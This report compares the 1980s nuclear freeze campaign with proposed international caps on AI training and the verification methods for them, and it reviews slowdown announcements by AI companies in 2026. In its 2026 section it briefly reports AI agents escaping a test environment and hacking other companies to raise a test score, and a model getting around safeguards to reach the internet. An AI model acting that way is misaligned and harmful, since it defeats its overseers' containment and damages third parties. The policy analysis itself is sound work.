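Several senators proposed a compromise they called a build-down, in which a country would retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed. This would have reduced the totals while allowing both sides to replace vulnerable weapons with safer ones. Reagan added a more detailed version to his START position. In October 1983 the Senate voted 84 to 13 against setting the proposal aside, but only on the understanding that its sponsors would withdraw it.

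### Could anyone check a halt to production?

SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them. A comprehensive freeze would also have covered testing and production, which Lowenthal and Freedman thought would be much harder to monitor than launchers alone. Deployment was the easiest part to monitor. Outside observers could also see test flights of whole missiles, but not laboratory tests of components. Production was hard to monitor, especially if the finished weapons stayed near the factory.

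Forsberg and her supporters argued that a total halt would be easier to check than a partial one. Any new missile would be evidence of cheating, whereas under a treaty that allowed some, observers would have to work out whether each one was a permitted type and within its quota. A country would also have to hide production, testing and deployment all at once to gain much. A Senate committee had made a similar argument in 1970, when the Senate voted 73 to 6 for a halt to further deployment.

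The size of the arsenals also helped their case. With 20,000 to 30,000 warheads on each side, a few dozen secret ones would have made almost no difference.

The Reagan administration said even very intrusive inspections could not show with much confidence that nobody was assembling warheads. Some analysts who had considered SALT verifiable shared this doubt and extended it to small missiles and aircraft with both nuclear and conventional uses. They expected both countries to reject the inspections a freeze would need. SALT II negotiators had struggled to define a heavy bomber because the Soviet Union used the same aircraft for reconnaissance.

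The Federation of American Scientists accepted that a freeze would need some right for each country to inspect sites in the other. It was hopeful because the Soviet Union had accepted such inspections in principle in talks on a nuclear test ban, but it admitted that a Soviet refusal might make a freeze impossible to negotiate. Verification was also a problem for reductions. The Reagan administration had still not agreed on how to verify its START proposal when the START talks broke off, although the National Academies judged that the proposal would have been easier to verify than a full freeze.

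Supporters had the strongest case on uranium and plutonium. The plants that make them are large, American intelligence already watched the Soviet ones, and international inspectors had experience checking civilian reactors. The case was also reasonable for large missiles, whose main factories were known, but it was weakest for warheads and small weapons. Allowing repairs and replacements weakened the case further, because some factories would have stayed open and activity at a factory would no longer have proved cheating. An AI freeze that let companies keep running their existing models would have a similar weakness, because they could use the same chips to train new ones.

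### What the campaign achieved

Wittner thinks the campaign largely succeeded. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Wittner also argues that Western disarmament groups influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and later agreed to the reductions the campaign had wanted.

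Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, is more sceptical, arguing that Reagan treated the campaign as a threat to his re-election, not as a reason to change his foreign policy, and that Wittner gives it too much credit for ending the arms race. The campaign had lost much of its strength before the 1984 election, and the military build-up continued. Peterson is more convincing about those years, because Reagan's statements about nuclear war changed well before his weapons programmes did. Wittner's evidence about Gorbachev is harder to dismiss, since Gorbachev himself acknowledged the influence of antiwar organisations. But it shows that the wider disarmament movement had influence in Moscow, not that the American freeze campaign changed policy in Washington.

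Historians also disagree about whether Reagan's call for deep cuts was mainly a way to defeat the freeze. John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites, writes that most observers saw START and Reagan's plan for missiles in Europe as attempts to stall arms control. White House records give this view some support. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wanted to promote START as an answer to the freeze campaign. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, argued that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" to win over any significant part of the movement. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists three National Security Council meetings on the START position between 21 April and 21 May, the first six weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution.

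The timing does not prove that Reagan was insincere. He had already proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind that plan, expected the Soviets to refuse, according to Peterson, but Reagan preferred reductions to limits on growth. The same offer later became the basis of a treaty. Most likely, Reagan wanted cuts and some of his officials wanted a proposal Moscow would reject. Whatever the motive, members of Congress who were afraid to vote against arms control could vote for reductions first, and in August 1982 that was just enough to defeat the freeze.

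The Soviet government, at least officially, supported a freeze. In May 1982 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed freezing the number of strategic weapons as soon as the START talks began. In October 1983 the Soviet Union submitted a proposal for a comprehensive freeze to the United Nations, where it passed by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against. For verification, the proposal relied on satellites, the existing compliance commission and unspecified "additional cooperative measures". American officials dismissed it as propaganda. The two governments never negotiated over it, so nobody found out how much inspection the Soviet Union would have accepted.

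Support in the United States was broad but not very deep. The Heritage Foundation noted that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that would leave their country behind or depend on Soviet good faith, so a vote for a "verifiable" freeze was not necessarily a vote for any treaty that negotiators could have obtained. Many members of Congress had backed the freeze and also voted for the MX missile. They could no longer do both once the campaign asked them to cut off money for new missiles, and some withdrew their support. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, promised to pursue a freeze, and Reagan won easily.

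## Proposed treaties that would cap AI training

Forsberg's freeze would have stopped the production of nuclear weapons and left the existing ones in place. Similarly, the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty would stop companies from training stronger models but let them keep running the ones they already have.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The other main proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts.

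### What the draft treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead the treaty and would have to agree on every major decision. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

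A developer whose training run needs approval would have to show its code, data and estimated compute, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would be at the site, and either country could refuse approval. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect a model trained with that much compute to be dangerous under current methods, and because the limit leaves some room for those methods to improve. It is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

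In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the draft treaty's training cap, and the draft would let people keep using them. The weights of many are public, so no government could stop their use. Governments could stop large modifications, which is why the draft separately limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. The cap is therefore below the level existing models have reached, but it is not a rollback, since nobody has to withdraw a model. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below current holdings, but that treaty, unlike the draft, required navies to scrap ships.

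Existing models could still go offline in one case, because a data centre's owner would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing.

The draft puts few controls on how people use existing models because it assumed, in August 2025, that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. That assumption now looks doubtful. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Companies could then use the models that the treaty leaves in service to look for better training methods.

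### Limits on research and chips

A limit on compute would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to use it more efficiently. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on training a model across many small, scattered sites, which inspectors would struggle to find. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Narrow applications such as drug discovery would stay legal.

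American law offers a partial precedent. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. Whether this is constitutional is still unsettled. The AI ban would go further by stopping the research as well as its publication.

The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility under constant monitoring, though its owner could keep it and use it to run existing models. A cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 of them could do it in under three hours, so inspectors would have to monitor large sites almost continuously.

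If a member suspected a secret site, it could request an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But both the United States and China would have to approve the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. They would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a similar inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

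The penalties start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

A country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. This would be a demanding condition for a government that is leaving to build stronger AI.

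### Plan A

In Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Training stops while they negotiate the details, then resumes slowly under joint supervision. Training stops again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restarts in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than one year.

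During a pause, companies would keep running existing models for customers and for safety research, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were doing only this work, known as inference. One way is to record the data going in and out of a group of chips, then rerun random samples on a computer the inspectors trust, using an approved copy of the model. If the same inputs give the same outputs, the chips were running that model. Inspectors could not reproduce the traffic from a training run this way.

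The two proposals differ most on whether stronger AI would help make AI safe. Plan A would resume training because better models could speed up safety research, and because it predicts that a complete halt would collapse within about a decade. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first human-level systems could solve the safety problem quickly, or that anyone could trust them to try. The difference would shrink if the research went badly. Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had learned to align AI with human aims, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

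The draft treaty would also ban research on better training methods, while Plan A would allow much of it but make companies share their methods openly. Governments could then notice a dangerous idea early and agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for making such decisions. The plan describes in detail how the two governments would monitor each other's chips, but not how they would settle a disagreement about what to allow.

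### Why a compute limit does not freeze capability

A fixed limit on compute will not pause AI development, even if it is set below what companies commonly use, because better data and training methods will keep improving the models (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The freeze on missile launchers had the same problem, because MIRVs let each missile carry several warheads.

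Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times. The table shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a run of 10^24 FLOP in later years, and how far the limit would have to fall to hold capability steady:

| Years after the limit | Equivalent today, at threefold gains | Equivalent today, at sixfold gains | Limit that would hold capability steady, at sixfold gains |
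|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If training became six times more efficient each year, even a limit set at a hundredth of the largest current run would stop holding capability below today's level after about two and a half years. Lowering the limit every year would work only for a while, because after three years the 16 H100s that anyone may own without monitoring could reach the lowered limit in about three and a half days.

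Progress would probably slow under a treaty, because both estimates come from a period when companies were spending more on research every year. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Some of the most important improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so they might do less for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

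However, much of the research takes little compute. About half the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100s and around 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty lets anyone own twice that many chips without monitoring, and it requires approval only for training runs that use at least ten times that much compute. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven.

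Developers can also improve a model after its initial training by training it further, writing better instructions for it, or letting it spend longer on each answer. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP applies only to changes in the weights, so the last two methods could make a model more useful without breaking any rule.

The treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately when it saw such gains, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If they disagreed, the limits would return to their previous level and capability would keep rising.

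### When should the limits end?

Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered how a country could leave a treaty that had not achieved it.

A fixed end date for the cap would be easy to check, but developers might spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. A council of safety experts could judge whether the danger had fallen, but governments might not accept its judgement. Finke recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. This order is sensible because negotiators in a hurry are unlikely to agree on what counts as safe.

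Finke would let countries withdraw in an emergency with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The draft treaty's 12-month notice period would give the remaining members longer to respond to a withdrawal, but it would also keep members bound for longer while an outsider caught up.

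### Which checks are ready?

Inspectors can check what happens in a known data centre much more easily than they can check what researchers are working on. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things governments could verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is and how much goes to training.

With current methods, chips must exchange far more data during training than during inference. If inspectors limit the connections between chips, the chips can still run models for customers but cannot train a large one. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and engineers elsewhere have built a prototype. The method would fail if researchers learned to train large models over slow connections, which is one reason the draft treaty bans that research.

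A network tap would reveal more by copying the data that passes between chips for inspectors to analyse. Prototypes exist, but Cankaya, in *Research Note*, lists several unsolved problems. Splitting an optical signal may leave it too weak to read, and nobody knows how quickly factories could make enough taps. Engineers have also yet to show that they can fit the system to an existing data centre.

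Scher lists 28 possible measures for research. Some have worked in other fields. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and its financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. A newer idea is to have an AI system read all of a company's code and report only violations. This would help with the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because foreign inspectors would not see the code. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

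| Check | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in known data centres | Usable now, but intrusive |
| Limits on connections between chips | Works in experiments; prototype exists |
| Network taps | Prototypes exist; full demonstration still needed |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five years of development |
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Usable now, but nobody can count on a report |
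| AI review of company code | Similar tools find bugs; none is ready for a treaty |
| Detection of small secret experiments | No reliable method |

A ban on very large training runs is therefore close to verifiable, as long as both countries admit inspectors or switch off chips that nobody can check. But it would stay effective for more than a year or two only if research were also banned, and a research ban is not close to verifiable.

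### How long could a pause last?

Even with good checks, a pause will last only while both countries prefer it to cheating. Gan built a model in November 2026 to estimate how long that might be. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (gap between the two countries)

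Here δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, about 10.6 percent in Gan's example. Borrowed ideas account for 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If only the leader stops, the follower has less to borrow as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up, not six.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more compute, so it catches up faster. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months to catch up. The leader's time to respond therefore shrinks even while both countries keep the agreement.

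Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. In the example, each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the technology at a further 4. The two share control equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs to one country are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
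|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer a mutual pause.

Monitoring can change this. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a cheat, and w the response window in months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay if

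1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which means at least a 32 percent chance of getting caught in time. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for m above 0.056. At that level the window must be at least 6.89 months long, and it becomes too short after 18.9 months:

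| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 a pause with enough monitoring is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing.

In this model, the minimum level of monitoring makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 percent would require m to be about 0.19 even at the start, more than three times the level either country would pay for. A government that believed a secret project could end in human extinction would probably not accept the minimum.

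### What would make it last longer?

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time to see how they affect the date:

| Change | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
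| Countries are equally advanced, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring.

The response window would stay at 12 months if compute stopped growing, but it shrinks as compute grows. The draft treaty lets the United States and China limit chip production each year for much the same reason. Plan A, by contrast, would continue data centre construction to give safety researchers more compute, which would shorten the window. Sharing training methods could shorten it further by letting the follower borrow ideas faster. Plan A's main pause lasts 60 months, more than three times what Gan's basic example supports, so it would need much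 cheaper monitoring or some way to destroy the extra compute if the deal broke down.

Most of the numbers are assumptions. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also assumes the costs and chances of catastrophe in the payoffs, the growth of compute, and a fixed 12-month window for catching the leader if it cheats. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The 81 percent share for borrowed ideas is the value that makes the model fit those judgments, not a measurement.

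Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on how dangerous a race would be. The AI Futures Project's scenario implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race too, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

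The model also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If being first to build such AI is what matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat. But the model also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder to keep.

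A pause becomes harder to keep if chips continue to accumulate, and inspections that are good enough in the first year may be too slow in the third. These findings are more reliable than the figure of 18.9 months, which is not a forecast.

### The United States and China

In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept a ban on large training runs, which would go much further. They suggest building up to a ban with hotlines, yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs. Taiwan would also have to cooperate, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement.

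If the United States stopped first and asked China to follow, it could not wait long for an answer. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, while Gan uses 12 months in an example.

Amir doubts that China would agree to stop while it was behind, and the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 because it was behind. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by sharing training methods, which would let China catch up on research. China might also prefer a deal to watching the American lead grow. But sharing the methods would shift the disadvantage to the United States, and Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

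### The case against any agreement

Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, but neither proposal depends on that idea. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments regulate nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. It is harder to say whether the chance is anywhere near 10 percent, and expert estimates vary widely.

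The benefits of a pause are also uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent in a race to about 7 percent. But that result assumes that all danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI safely. If the second country carries on with weaker safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even with the pause.

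A treaty would also give governments a lot of power. They would interview researchers, track where they work, and decide which experiments are legal. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is far away or impossible, people would live under this surveillance for decades and get little in return.

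The most serious practical objection is that the treaty could collapse after years of compliance. Both countries would then have more chips than when they stopped, so a new race could go faster than the one they avoided. A long pause also gives a secret project more time to succeed. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between keeping a treaty that a rival could be breaking in secret and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

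## The slowdown AI companies announced in 2026

Neither of those treaties exists, but in the second half of 2026 the leading American AI companies began to slow some of their work or promised to. They called this "pacing the frontier". Almost everything they announced concerned models they had not yet built or released, and none of it was legally binding.

### From a petition to a delay

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

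A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and signing did not commit them to anything.

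The signatories of this modest request included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatories and quotes a count that they included about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft, because readers would think of hacking while many signatories had human extinction in mind.

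On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores (Axios 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*).

Amodei went further than the petition on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow down now, because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because a more capable version of OpenAI's escaped agents could do enormous damage. He did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps:

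1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would help outsiders check a speed limit but does not set one. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

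On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. An internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The halt lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

While that halt was still in force, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the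 accord binding.

The most specific promises came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by then. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

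Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits would rise as safeguards improve. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

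| Announcement | What the company did or promised | What its leaders or staff only urged | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Nothing | Tools for a later slowdown | Future |
| OpenAI, August | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | – | In training |
| Amodei, September | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Shared limits on pace; talks with China | Mostly future |
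| OpenAI, September | 11-day halt in training and testing | – | Its most capable |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining delay; 14-day wait | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; government power to block models | Next model; each new frontier model |
| OpenAI, November | Nothing new | Shared limits on capability | Future |

None of these steps took a model away from customers. The 14-day wait comes closest to restricting an existing model, since it temporarily bars one use of a finished system.

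### How much time would this buy?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The steps he announced in November would gain much less time, according to estimates by the AI Futures Project. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

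*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither confirms the other. Both also assume that companies keep waiting as AI development accelerates, but Anthropic has called its own wait an experiment.

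The pretraining delay may matter even less. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run waits, so the company loses little of its progress. If Lifland is right, the delay therefore required little sacrifice from Anthropic and does little for safety.

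In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants it to stop. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he thought the offer was closer to 85 km/h.

The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

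### What should a speed limit measure?

OpenAI wants to base the limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses the term perplexity, which is the same measure on another scale (e^loss). In November Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies set common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

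Loss is attractive as a measure because it does not depend on a set of test questions that models soon outgrow, a problem for other measures. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test. A limit could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the first objection:

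| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. SALT I's limit on launchers had the same weakness.

Companies would also need a shared test to apply a common limit. Each company now measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and share the data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much research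 AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Somebody outside the company has to check such figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic in October and found that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed material that might help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence was missing. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control, where the secrets are military rather than commercial. An outside evaluator eases the problem if rivals trust a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see.

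### Limits on how companies use their chips

It is also possible to limit what goes into AI research and leave its results alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer the US government four options, starting with the easiest:

| Option | Example | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause in improving frontier models | All compute goes to serving customers | That none goes to training or research |
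| Minimum shares of compute for other work | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | How the company divides its compute |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models finished at least nine months ago | Which models researchers use |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk a month | Independent experts' estimates of the danger |

They would introduce these in order but choose only one of the middle two. The second option would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. This would discourage them from passing off work on stronger models as safety research, since competitors could read what they published. The nine months in the third option are almost 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait.

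Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option in theory, but it relies on estimates that nobody yet knows how to make well.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) developed the second option in more detail in November. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and on which hardware. It would then classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the records. Once this system worked, companies would limit capability research to 15 percent of their compute and use the rest mainly to serve customers and study safety.

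Reducing capability research to 15 percent of compute would go further than a freeze, because companies would have to cut work they already do. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, which is not a measurement of any real company, capability research starts at 64 percent of compute, so it would have to shrink by about three quarters.

However, the plan would not roll back any model. In one version of the illustration, with research at about 20 percent, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Existing models would be used more widely, so state hazard could increase even as step hazard came more slowly.

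The limit also applies to a share of compute, not an amount. A company that cut research from 64 to 15 percent of its compute would be using as much for research as before once its total compute reached 4.3 times its original level. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that takes about a year. Larsen and Dean do not expect the cap to be enough for long. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year, and they would use that year to put a stronger regime in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

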